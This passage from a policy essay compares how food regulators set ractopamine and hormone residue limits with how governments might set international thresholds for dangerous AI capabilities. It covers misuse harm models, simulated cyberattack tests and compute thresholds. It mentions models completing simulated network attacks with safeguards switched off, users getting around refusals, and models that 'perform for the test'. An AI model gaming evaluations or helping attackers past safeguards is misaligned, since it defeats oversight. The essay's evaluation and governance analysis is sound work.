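Lung was harder to assess because JECFA had no correction factor for it and no agreed estimate of how much people eat. A rough calculation showed that eating 300 grams of lung a day would exceed the acceptable intake in two of the three Chinese studies. JECFA kept its limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat, and suggested that lung might need "specific risk management measures," which left the problem to governments.

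That conclusion made an exception only for lung, which is hard to reconcile with the 61 µg for kidney. FAO also reports less cautious correction factors, which reduce the intake from the standard basket to about 23 µg, and the conclusion holds under those.

A common limit can depend on whose pigs were tested as well as on diets. After a rough conversion between the Chinese tests and the original ones, FAO found that the upper range of residues in kidney was 174 to 321 µg/kg in the Chinese studies and 82 µg/kg in the original ones. If JECFA had based its kidney limit on even the lowest Chinese figure, kidney alone would have contributed 52 µg to the basket, and the total would have exceeded 60 µg.

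### Which steps exist for AI

Most steps of the food calculation have some counterpart in AI, but few of the counterparts are equally well developed.

| Step | Ractopamine | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Dose without effect | 67 µg/kg of body weight | Capability at which trials find no uplift; they measure success at tasks, not actual harm |
| Safety factor | 50 | No accepted convention |
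| Acceptable intake | 60 µg a day | Tolerable harm; California's law gives a size but no probability |
| Diet | Standard basket | Who can use the model, and under what controls |
| Limit | 10, 40 or 90 µg/kg, depending on tissue | Capability threshold, possibly different for each kind of release |

The largest gap is between capability and harm. Toxicologists can give volunteers increasing doses and monitor their hearts, but nobody can give criminals increasingly capable AI models to measure the harm that results. Anyone who wants a threshold based on harm has to estimate how capability leads to harm by modeling how attacks happen.

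### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues propose such a model for deliberate misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected annual harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. The result is calculated with and without AI, and the differences are added up for all types of attack. The total is then multiplied by a release factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and lower if the developer restricts access. The factor can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

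Suppose criminals make a million attempts a year at some fraud, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The annual harm is $500 million. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts by 10 percent and the success rate to 1.2 percent, the harm rises to $660 million, so the model adds $160 million. With a release factor of 0.1 for vetted customers, it would add $16 million.

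Many attacks have several stages. For these, *P* is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Where attackers have a choice of routes, such as getting into a network by phishing or through a software flaw, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one route works.

For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. They calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to that if the public could use it. About $49.65 billion of the increase comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and common malware, and the rest from more capable groups, including states.

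They compare the total with $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. They calculate that a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to get below that threshold. The total is far above the threshold for public release and clearly below it for purely internal use, while the result for vetted customers depends on the assumptions.

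### Why the cyber estimate is fragile

The $500 billion baseline has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure in the model scales with the baseline, so with this uncertainty alone, the headline figure could be from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The baseline also includes spending on security, which is a cost of crime but not property damage, and leaves out stolen intellectual property.

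The division of the baseline among types of attack is even weaker. Anterola and colleagues chose the attempts, success rates and losses to add up to $500 billion, so the large share for low-skill attacks is an assumption rather than a finding. They also chose the release factors without a source. They acknowledge both points and describe the figures as illustrative.

They also assume that AI does not help defenders. If AI-based defenses prevented half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the headline estimate would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented three-quarters, to $30.7 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because the model ties the number of new attacks to the existing number, while autonomous systems could launch far more.

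Anterola and colleagues consider one conclusion robust, that the estimated harm from public release exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. This is true, but it depends heavily on the choice of threshold. With a baseline of $500 billion, any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2 percent would exceed $1 billion. Their headline estimate is an increase of nearly 14 percent. California's $1 billion figure also applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes around the world. Anterola and colleagues use the figure only as a reference for scale, and a government that adopted it as a limit on annual harm would need to justify it separately.

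### Release conditions as a diet

In this calculation, release conditions determine the exposure that turns a hazard into a risk, as diets do in the food calculation.

Diets are much easier to measure than release conditions. JECFA could find out how much kidney the heaviest consumers in China eat because a national survey had collected the data. For release conditions, the equivalent data would include how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around a model's refusals, and how often thieves steal accounts or weights. Anterola and colleagues note that this information is scattered and may not all be public.

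Attackers also look for the weakest form of access, whereas people who eat pork don't seek out extra ractopamine. An average across users can therefore be badly misleading, because a control that stops 99 percent of customers from misusing a model may stop few of those determined to do so. A release factor should describe the attackers who cause most of the harm, just as the Chinese objection concerned people who eat a lot of offal.

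Models cross borders more easily than meat does, so governments have good reason to agree on a standard set of release conditions, like the food basket, and to set a threshold for each. The set might consist of internal use, access for vetted customers, public access and published weights. Leaving out published weights would repeat the mistake of leaving out lung, because they could create the highest exposure.

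### What a safety factor can and cannot replace

AI researchers can measure a model's performance, such as how often it completes a simulated attack with a stated budget and set of tools, and report the uncertainty in that rate. They can also make rough estimates of scale, which help negotiators see which assumptions matter. They cannot yet set an acceptable level of capability the way JECFA set an acceptable intake of ractopamine. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a test result rather than on their own dollar estimate, and they found too little evidence to calculate a figure for biological weapons.

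Governments could wait for better data, as JECFA did in 1992, but by the time JECFA set an acceptable intake for ractopamine in 2004, 22 countries had already approved the drug for pigs. If AI scientists declined to give a number, developers would likewise go on releasing models under whatever rules their own governments had.

The alternative is to act on poor data and add a safety factor. JECFA did this to some extent, since its extra factor of 5 was partly meant to account for the study's small size. EFSA objected that a larger factor should not compensate for doubts about the no-effect dose, because with so many uncertainties the result would be "more or less arbitrary."

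That argument applies even more strongly to expected harm from AI, because the starting figure is largely assumed. If a regulator divided the $1 billion yardstick by ten to allow for the uncertain baseline, the permitted increase in cybercrime would be 0.02 percent, which is too small to detect. Dividing by ten would therefore turn the threshold into a ban on public release, even though nobody had argued for one.

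A safety factor is easier to defend when it covers a gap that someone has measured. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use, giving models ten times the computation improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. Governments could reasonably set a threshold below the score that worries them, to allow for attackers with larger computing budgets than the testers had. They could do the same for differences between laboratories, such as the 22-percentage-point gap between Singapore's and South Korea's results on the same model. Such a factor allows for known weaknesses in a test, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect at a given score.

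The size of the safety factor would remain partly a political choice. With a factor of 100 instead of 50, the acceptable intake of ractopamine would have been about 40 µg a day, and the limits would have failed JECFA's check. Negotiators should therefore agree on the factor separately from the test, preferably before they know which models the factor would put over the threshold.

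## When agreement fails: narrow votes and trade disputes over food limits

Codex reaches nearly all of its decisions by consensus. At its 2023 session, it adopted 426 pesticide limits and more than 400 provisions on food additives this way, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023). The only vote at that session was on zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle grow faster. Earlier votes on other growth promoters, beef hormones and ractopamine, were much closer, and the EU kept its bans after losing both.

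### How a voluntary limit acquired legal weight

In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament, as Hansard (1995) records, that Codex limits do not bind the countries that belong to Codex. This was true, but since January of that year a country that ignored them had been more exposed to a trade dispute. The reason was the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which governs food safety rules that affect international trade:

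- If a national rule conforms to a Codex standard, WTO law presumes that it is lawful.
- A country may be stricter than Codex if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection, but its rule must rest on an assessment of the risks.
- If the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally. It must then seek better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

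A country that loses a dispute and keeps its rule can face retaliatory tariffs. Countries need evidence for their rules whether or not Codex has set a limit. The WTO's representative told one session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission that governments might have to justify their rules even where no Codex text existed. A Codex limit mainly protects the countries that adopt it, and it gives exporters an argument against those that don't.

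Governments soon became warier of what they were adopting. In 1995 France reserved its position on several cereal and pulse standards because even their optional provisions could serve as a reference at the WTO. The United States, like the Europeans, has complained after losing a vote. When the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16 at another session, the United States objected that members had not had time to consider the legal effects.

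### Beef hormones

American farmers give growth hormones to about two-thirds of their cattle. The EU began restricting these hormones in 1981 and has refused meat from treated animals since 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) traces the ban partly to illegal hormone use in French veal and reports of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. It adds that European farmers feared competition from cheaper American beef.

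In 1995, proposed limits for five hormones reached the last step of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's approval process. Some delegations wanted to adopt them immediately, while others wanted to wait for a European scientific conference later that year. According to the Commission's report of the session, Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 28 votes to 31. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, in which the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer called the secrecy regrettable and warned that the Community might reconsider its participation in Codex. Several member states immediately dissociated themselves from the warning.

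At the same session, delegates voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Britain had voted to postpone the limits for beef hormones but voted against postponing these, and South Korea did the reverse. The postponement lasted much longer than anyone had proposed. The limits were still at the last step twenty years later, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015), although JECFA had by then assessed the hormone three times.

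#### The ruling

The United States and Canada took the beef ban to the WTO in 1996. A WTO panel ruled the next year that the EU had failed to base its ban on Codex standards, lacked a proper risk assessment, and had arbitrarily accepted some risks while banning others. In 1998, the appeal judges upheld only the finding about the risk assessment. According to *EC – Hormones*, a summary of the case, they held that a country can base its rules on Codex standards without conforming to them. CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*, an EU news item, reports that the European Commission welcomed the decision as a victory for consumers.

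The EU still had to produce a risk assessment. Much of its evidence, including work by IARC, concerned the general hazard that the hormones could cause cancer, but it needed evidence about the risk from residues in meat from treated cattle. The WTO's appeal report also found that the panel had been wrong to treat the difficulty of controlling farmers' use of hormones as irrelevant. JECFA sets its limits on the assumption that farmers use a drug as directed, but a government may take misuse into account.

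The close Codex vote mattered little in this case. The EU lost because it had no adequate risk assessment, which the agreement requires whether or not Codex has set a limit.

#### Tariffs, then a quota

The EU missed the May 1999 deadline for completing its assessment and refused to lift the ban. In July the United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs on European goods. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* puts the level of retaliation at US$116.8 million for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. The EU commissioned 17 studies and rewrote its law in 2003. It permanently banned one hormone, estradiol-17β, which its scientists considered carcinogenic, and provisionally banned the other five, citing insufficient evidence.

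A second WTO case ended inconclusively in 2008. The appeal judges reversed a panel's findings against the new ban but could not complete their own analysis of it, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. The EU could keep its ban, and the United States could keep its tariffs.

The two sides eventually settled by trading more beef. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without hormones, starting at 20,000 tons a year and rising to 45,000 (Office of the US Trade Representative [USTR], 2009). The United States suspended its tariffs in return. American producers then complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling the quota. Under a further agreement in 2019, the EU reserved 35,000 tons for the United States, to be phased in over seven years. American duty-free exports at the time were only about 13,000 tons, according to USTR's *United States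 and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019). The ban was still in force thirty years after it took effect, but American ranchers who raised cattle without hormones had a larger market.

Trade negotiators took a similar approach in 2025. In May, the United States and Britain agreed on reciprocal quotas of 13,000 metric tons of beef, while Britain kept its ban on hormone-treated meat. In a joint statement in August, the United States and the EU promised simpler certificates for pork and dairy products, but the EU did not commit to accepting growth promoters.

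### Ractopamine

By 2011 the ractopamine limits had been stuck at the last step of the Codex process for several years. The Codex chair had tried to mediate through a group of eleven members, including the United States, the EU and China, but the group could not agree, and the EU complained that the process had not always been neutral. The official record, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), shows that delegates then argued at length about whether they were allowed to vote.

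Codex rules require every effort at consensus before a vote. When the United States called for a vote on the limits, some delegations that supported them opposed voting because they thought consensus was still possible. The chair decided to ask the members whether they wanted to vote, which led to a dispute over whether to decide that question by secret ballot. Members chose a secret ballot by 64 votes to 54, with 6 abstentions, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate*. The secret ballot left the status of the limits unchanged.

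A year later Ghana asked for a vote. The EU's observer had condemned a secret ballot in 1995, but this time the EU requested one, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Members agreed by 68 votes to 64 to proceed, and then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions. Adoption needed 69 of the 136 votes cast, so the limits would have failed if one delegation had changed sides.

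The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. In *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), reprinted by the pig-industry website 3tres3, the EU said that its ban would remain and that China, Russia, India and others would also keep their positions. EU ministers confirmed the ban that October. An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), asked the European Commission to ensure that exporting countries kept a separate, ractopamine-free supply chain for the EU. Exporters to the EU still had to avoid the drug altogether, whatever Codex allowed.

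Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, predicted that the new limits would make such bans easier to challenge at the WTO and that the challengers would probably win. But they doubted that such a narrowly adopted standard could carry the same weight as one adopted by consensus. No WTO panel had ruled on the question by 2025, perhaps because exporters had learned from the hormone case that a market can stay closed even after they win a ruling.

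### Zilpaterol

In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess the drug zilpaterol, arguing that the EU would block any consensus on limits and the work would be wasted. Codex requested the assessment anyway, after a UN lawyer advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always gone to JECFA. In 2022 members voted to advance the resulting limits by one stage but, as the University of Reading (2022) reports, refused to change the rules to allow immediate adoption.

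The chair then consulted roughly 90 members and found no further objections to the science. At the 2023 session, almost everyone agreed that JECFA's assessment was a sound basis for limits in muscle, liver and kidney. Thailand accepted those limits but was concerned about people who eat other organs. China had raised a similar concern about ractopamine.

Countries agreed on the science but not on the limits for zilpaterol. Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat produced with the drug only by mutual agreement. Leprêtre (2024), a specialist in food regulation, reports that China supported the footnote, while others feared that it would create "second class standards." The EU offered to let the limits reach the last step of the approval process if Codex would hold them there, as it had done with somatotropin. Codex rejected both ideas and adopted the limits by 88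 votes to 49. Some of the countries in favor were developing countries that did not permit the drug but wanted a limit for checking imported meat.

| Year | Question put to the vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the beef hormone limits | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt the beef hormone limits | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the somatotropin limits | 33 | 31 | 6 |
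| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023 | Adopt the zilpaterol limits | 88 | 49 | 11 |

### Was politics blocking science?

In a joint statement with the agriculture department, USTR (2011) argued that Codex's own scientists had three times found ractopamine safe and that other countries were blocking limits for the drug over questions outside Codex's mandate. The delay harmed poorer countries in particular, because many of them rely on Codex for safety assessments they cannot afford to do themselves. American delegates also pointed out that a limit would not oblige any government to let its own farmers use the drug.

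The EU replied that the science was not settled, citing EFSA's criticism of the study of six volunteers. It also held that Codex, as a body that manages risks, should consider animal welfare and consumers' wishes. In conclusions reprinted by 3tres3 (2012), EU ministers said adoption by such a slim majority undermined the credibility of Codex standards. China had made a similar argument in 2011, saying that it and the EU together produced 70 percent of the world's pork and that a pork standard both rejected would not be credible.

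Both sides could cite the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*. The first principle requires standards to rest on sound scientific analysis, and the second allows Codex to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. Under the fourth, members who agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ on other matters may decline to accept a standard without blocking it. Codex approved these principles at the same 1995 session as the hormone limits. The EU proposed deleting the fourth principle and then opposed the statement.

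The text favors the exporters on the role of consumers' wishes. Under the criteria attached to the principles, Codex should consider only factors that countries can accept worldwide, and some legitimate national concerns do not qualify. A European dislike of growth promoters is such a concern. But the exporters overstated their case when they called the science on ractopamine settled, given EFSA's objections. Their argument was much stronger for zilpaterol, because opponents had largely accepted the scientific assessment.

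The EU's complaint about legitimacy also has some merit. Even the United States said, after winning the 2012 vote, that voting should be a rare exception. Exporters usually answer that an outvoted country can decline to accept the standard. This is of limited use to the EU because the WTO agreement gives weight to a Codex standard whether or not a country has accepted it.

The remedies in the EU's draft included requiring a large majority and suspending a proposed standard until members reached consensus, but these would have created a different problem. The zilpaterol limits won 64 percent of the votes cast, so they would have failed under a two-thirds rule even though hardly anyone disputed the science.

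### A contested limit that passed by consensus

Another disputed limit, on trisodium citrate in cow's milk, passed at the 2023 session without a vote. Dairy companies can use the additive to keep heat-treated milk stable, but delegates had disagreed for years about whether cow's milk needed it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) describes the adopted rule as restrictive. According to Leprêtre, it allows up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram, measured as citric acid, in sterilized and ultra-heat-treated cow's milk. Producers may use the additive only when particular environmental conditions have left the raw milk naturally low in citrate, and only to make up for that shortfall.

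The disagreement was about when producers needed the additive, so a narrower permission could satisfy both sides. A technical committee had agreed on the wording months before the session. The EU objected to ractopamine and zilpaterol because it opposed growth promotion itself, so halving the limit would not have satisfied it. Britain's footnote on zilpaterol resembled the note on milk, but it came late and dealt with trade between countries, not the conditions of use.

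Codex can reach consensus without satisfying every member. The EU recorded reservations about several of the pesticide limits adopted in 2023 but did not force a vote on them. Codex had also adopted a limit for cadmium in cocoa powder although the EU, Russia and others disagreed, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023).

### What disagreement costs exporters

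The best-known estimate of the cost of differing food limits concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by molds on nuts and grain that can cause liver cancer. *Saving two in a billion* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001) examined how trade between nine African and fifteen European countries varied with European limits from 1989 to 1998, when each country still set its own. It used that relationship to predict the effect of a stricter EU-wide limit. It estimated that, compared with an international standard, the EU limit would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts by 64 percent, or $670 million, and prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people.

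Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?*, found no significant effect on African groundnut exports from the EU's tighter 2002 limits. They thought supply problems in Africa mattered more. Their study covers only groundnuts, so it does not refute the prediction for cereals or dried fruit. But the $670 million was a forecast, and later trade did not bear it out for one of the main products, which is a good reason not to quote it as a known loss.

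### When to vote on an AI threshold

The governments that lost the votes on growth promoters wanted stricter limits than Codex had adopted, and they could still protect their consumers by refusing imports. In a vote on an AI threshold, the losers might well be governments that wanted a looser one, and the majority could not protect itself from their developers' models by refusing imports. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a threshold that either country rejected would leave much of the danger in place, however large the majority. China's argument about pork applies even more strongly to AI thresholds.

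A vote is more useful when the losing countries do not have to change what they do and other countries need a standard. A government without its own testing institute might want a common AI threshold, just as some importers wanted a limit for zilpaterol. Votes could also settle details of measurement, such as how many attempts a test should include, because a delegation that loses gives up little. Codex waited twenty years for consensus on somatotropin, and a similar wait over measurement details would leave an AI test obsolete before anyone adopted it.

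Thresholds are harder to agree on when they have legal consequences. A delegation might accept a threshold as a description of dangerous models but oppose it if courts or trade panels could use it against the delegation's own laws. Legal pressure can also help by prompting research, as when the EU commissioned its 17 studies after losing at the WTO, but those studies did not end the dispute. Negotiators would do better to settle a threshold's legal effect before they discuss the number.

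Governments would need particular care in setting a common minimum for AI thresholds. If they copied the WTO's presumption in favor of international standards, a country with a stricter threshold might have to defend it with a risk assessment, which could discourage countries from going beyond the minimum. If they required no justification at all, a government could use a strict threshold to keep out foreign competitors. A milder duty in the WTO agreement might suit AI better. A country whose food rule restricts another's exports and does not follow an international standard must explain its reasons on request. Applied to AI thresholds without the threat of tariffs, this duty would expose weak justifications but leave the stricter country free to keep its threshold.

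Governments could also agree on the evidence about a model before they argue over restricting it, as Codex members agreed on the science of zilpaterol before they voted. Negotiators should ask each delegation what threshold it would accept before they draft one. For growth promoters, the EU would accept only a limit of effectively zero, and it had said so before JECFA began work on zilpaterol. A delegation that takes a similar position on AI is unlikely to change it because of another study, but it might accept a threshold that covers fewer kinds of release.

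## Deciding how precise the shared threshold should be

Negotiators who can't agree on a numerical threshold can usually agree on vaguer wording. A wide range of governments could sign an agreement that uses the term "substantial uplift" because it commits them to little. Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a precise threshold, but delegations can also see exactly what they are giving up by accepting one.

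### Rules, standards and treaties

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers who ban driving faster than 55 miles an hour decide what is prohibited before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. The rule takes lawmakers more work to write, because they have to find out which speeds are dangerous, but under the standard drivers and courts have to work out what "excessive" means each time. Kaplow concludes that rules are worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

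This reasoning favors a standard, because developers release only a few advanced models a year. But Kaplow assumes a country whose courts will eventually settle what "excessive" means. No single court has authority over the United States, the European Union and China, so each would interpret "substantial uplift" for itself, and one vague threshold would become several different ones. A court ruling after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent it.

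Precision can sometimes make agreement easier. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people often agree on a particular result while disagreeing about the reasons. Two people may both want to save an endangered species, one out of duty to nature and the other because it might yield a medicine. Similarly, a government worried about ransomware and one worried about foreign spies could both accept a specific hacking test as the trigger for safeguards, although they would argue for years about expected harm. But when the test goes out of date, governments that never shared a reason for it have little to guide them in choosing a replacement.

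Political scientists have studied a related conflict between how many states join a treaty and how much it requires of them, which they call its depth. A treaty that has to satisfy everyone at the outset tends to require little. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states can get a deeper treaty by starting with the most willing members and admitting others later. Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict arises only if all members must adopt the same policy. If each can commit to a different level, a reluctant newcomer doesn't weaken the others' commitments.

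A treaty's depth, or how much it requires of its members, is different from its precision, since a precise treaty can require almost nothing. But vague wording lets a reluctant state join a treaty that only looks deep. Gilligan's answer is more honest. The GHS already works that way, with exact definitions and duties set by each country, though this approach is less suited to harms that cross borders. Starting with the most willing states would achieve little for AI unless they included the United States and China.

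### Wording, measurement and consequence

Negotiators can leave three things vague, and the price is different for each.

Vague wording in a threshold postpones disagreement about its meaning until a finished model is waiting for release and the developer has the most money at stake. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber refers to "reasonably hardened targets," and two competent security engineers could disagree about whether a given company's network qualifies. In most current frameworks, the developer would also settle that disagreement.

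There is still a serious argument for some vagueness of this kind. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test," and that oversight should rely on inquiry instead. If the standard is an exact test, a developer that has passed it can refuse to discuss anything else, but a general standard lets an inspector ask about a danger that no test covers.

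Vague measurement is deceptive because a threshold that contains a number can look exact. Suppose governments agree that a model is dangerous if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in a fifth of its attempts, but don't specify the network, the computing budget or the software. Each laboratory would choose its own conditions, so identical models could end up on opposite sides of the threshold while the governments believed they had agreed on a common standard.

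If a threshold's wording and measurement are exact but its consequence is left open, everyone at least knows which models have crossed it. Crossing may change nothing, but that failure is easy to see, and governments can add duties later without reopening the definition. So of the three, the consequence is usually the best one to compromise on and the measurement is the worst.

### A trigger at the first completed attack

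Anterola and colleagues propose one of the most precise AI thresholds so far. It uses The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed in April 2026. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the full attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would use fixed software, a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and a number of attempts announced in advance.

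Setting the threshold at zero is partly a political choice. Anyone who proposes 5 percent has to explain why it isn't 4 or 6. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completion marks a change that is harder to dispute. Revised results are also less likely to change whether a model crosses a threshold of zero. The first report on Mythos Preview listed 3 completions in 10 attempts, and a later one listed 6. Both results are above zero, but only the second is above half of all attempts.

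Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent for its true success rate. Ten straight failures rule out only rates above 26 percent at the same confidence level, yet Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, as below 5 percent. To show that a rate is below 5 percent, testers would need 59 failures in a row.

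If a model's true completion rate is *p*, the probability of at least one completion in *n* independent attempts is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Two laboratories that each make *n* attempts reach different verdicts with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

| True completion rate | Triggered in 10 attempts | Triggered in 50 attempts | Two laboratories disagree, 10 attempts each | Two laboratories disagree, 50 attempts each |
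|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 17% | 48% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 48% | 14% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 19% | Under 0.1% |

Two laboratories that each made ten attempts on a model with a true rate of 5 percent would therefore disagree almost half the time. This assumes identical equipment and equally skilled testers, so all of the disagreement is due to chance. The differences in method that separated Singapore's results from South Korea's would cause further disagreement.

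Making more attempts shifts the disagreement between laboratories to weaker models but doesn't remove it. At 50 attempts, two laboratories mostly agree about a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, but they disagree nearly half the time about one that succeeds 1 percent of the time. The number of attempts in effect sets the threshold. With ten attempts, a model has an even chance of triggering safeguards if its true success rate is 6.7 percent. With 50 attempts, that rate drops to 1.4 percent. A delegation that wanted a more lenient threshold could therefore ask for fewer attempts without changing the wording.

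To keep the verdict from depending on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This condition adds nothing, because a single completion already rules out a rate of zero. One completion in ten attempts gives an interval from 0.0025 to 0.45, and even one in a thousand would give a lower end above zero.

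The condition would matter if the lower end had to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5 percent, a model would need three completions in ten attempts to trigger safeguards, so GPT-5.5 would not have triggered them. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would also fail to trigger them about two times in three. The opposite rule would apply safeguards until testers showed that the rate was below 5 percent, which takes those 59 failures.

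Both rules use the same 5 percent, but one puts the burden of proof on the regulator and the other puts it on the developer. Regulatory cultures differ on who should bear that burden, so a dispute between delegations about confidence intervals is likely to be partly about precaution. A statistician can tell the delegations what each rule would catch, but not which rule to prefer.

If every government counted a completion in any recognized laboratory, two laboratories making ten attempts each would provide 20 attempts in total, and a model with a true completion rate of 5 percent would trigger safeguards 64 percent of the time. Governments would still miss more than a third of such models, but they would all miss the same ones.

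### How quickly a precise test goes out of date

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

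*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the speed surprised the test's designers. *GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer," and *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) describes the institute as caught off guard.

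Written tests used to last longer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard measure of a model's knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies then stopped reporting their scores, presumably because little room for improvement remained. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. MMLU lasted about five years, while models went from first completing AISI's easier simulation to completing its hardest one in eight months.

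A threshold may still be appropriate even if every new model crosses it. If a completed attack on a weakly defended network justified safeguards in April, it still did in December. But governments can no longer use that threshold to tell which models need stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues foresaw this and set a higher level at autonomous attacks on hardened targets, which models arguably reached within five months of the proposal. If an international agreement named one test and took two years to ratify, its threshold would probably no longer distinguish between the leading models by the time it came into force.

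### Compute as a precise substitute

Counting the operations used in training avoids most of these difficulties. The count doesn't depend on luck, and it can keep rising after developers run out of tests. But it measures dangerous capabilities only indirectly, and evidence from December 2026 makes that weakness look worse.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure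 includes later stages of training as well as the first. A reply notes that because McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks this is far too low. He puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher, and worries about the cost to smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an earlier post, from October, in which he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

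McCandlish and Sacks could both be right. The largest models may use 10²⁷ operations while some very capable models use less than 10²⁶, and ordinary start-ups may soon pass 10²⁵. If so, no single compute threshold would separate dangerous models from harmless ones, no matter how precisely developers count operations. Exempting small firms, as Anthropic suggests, would spare most of the companies Sacks has in mind, but it would also exempt a small firm that built a dangerous model. Compute is still useful as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

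### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Developers measure the result on text the model has not seen. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token that actually came next in a text of *n* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ  and  perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

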